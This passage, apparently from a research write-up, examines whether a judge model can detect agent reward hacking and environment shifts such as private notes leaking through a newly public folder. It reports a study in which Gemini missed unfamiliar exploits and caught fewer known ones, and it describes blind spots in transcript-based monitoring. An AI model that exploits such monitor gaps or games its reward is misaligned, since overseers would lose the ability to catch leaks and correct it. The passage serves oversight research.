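These results don't rule out a general detector for both reward hacking and environment shift. A capable judge model might be one, if people told it the goal and showed it the effects of the agent's actions. Suppose the judge has been told that no private data may leave the company, and the record shows that an outside computer has just opened a private note. The judge could conclude that the proxy had failed, even without earlier examples of such a case. It could also recognise private notes in web searches without a list of known hacks or risky tools. With tools, it could test whether the folder was public.

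This is the best case for generality, but it relies on reasoning that judges don't always manage. In Kezendirane's study, Gemini usually described an unfamiliar exploit correctly but never flagged it. With the known exploits, Gemini caught fewer attempts when Kezendirane added an explicit account of how each step changed the task's state. The number fell from 11 to 9 of 14 with one set of instructions and from 10 to 6 with another. A stronger judge might make better use of such evidence about effects.

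If the record contains only the save_note calls, even a perfect judge can't tell whether notes are leaking. Saying so is useful if it leads someone to look at the folder, but the judge would have had just as much reason to say so every day before the update.

A judge that investigates for itself needs a connection outside the company's network and permission to use it. It also has to identify that privacy depends on who can open the folder, and keep checking, because nothing in the agent's behaviour will signal the update when it happens. A good model might be better than most engineers at identifying such dependencies, but there is little evidence on this because researchers have mostly tested judges on records that someone else had already collected.
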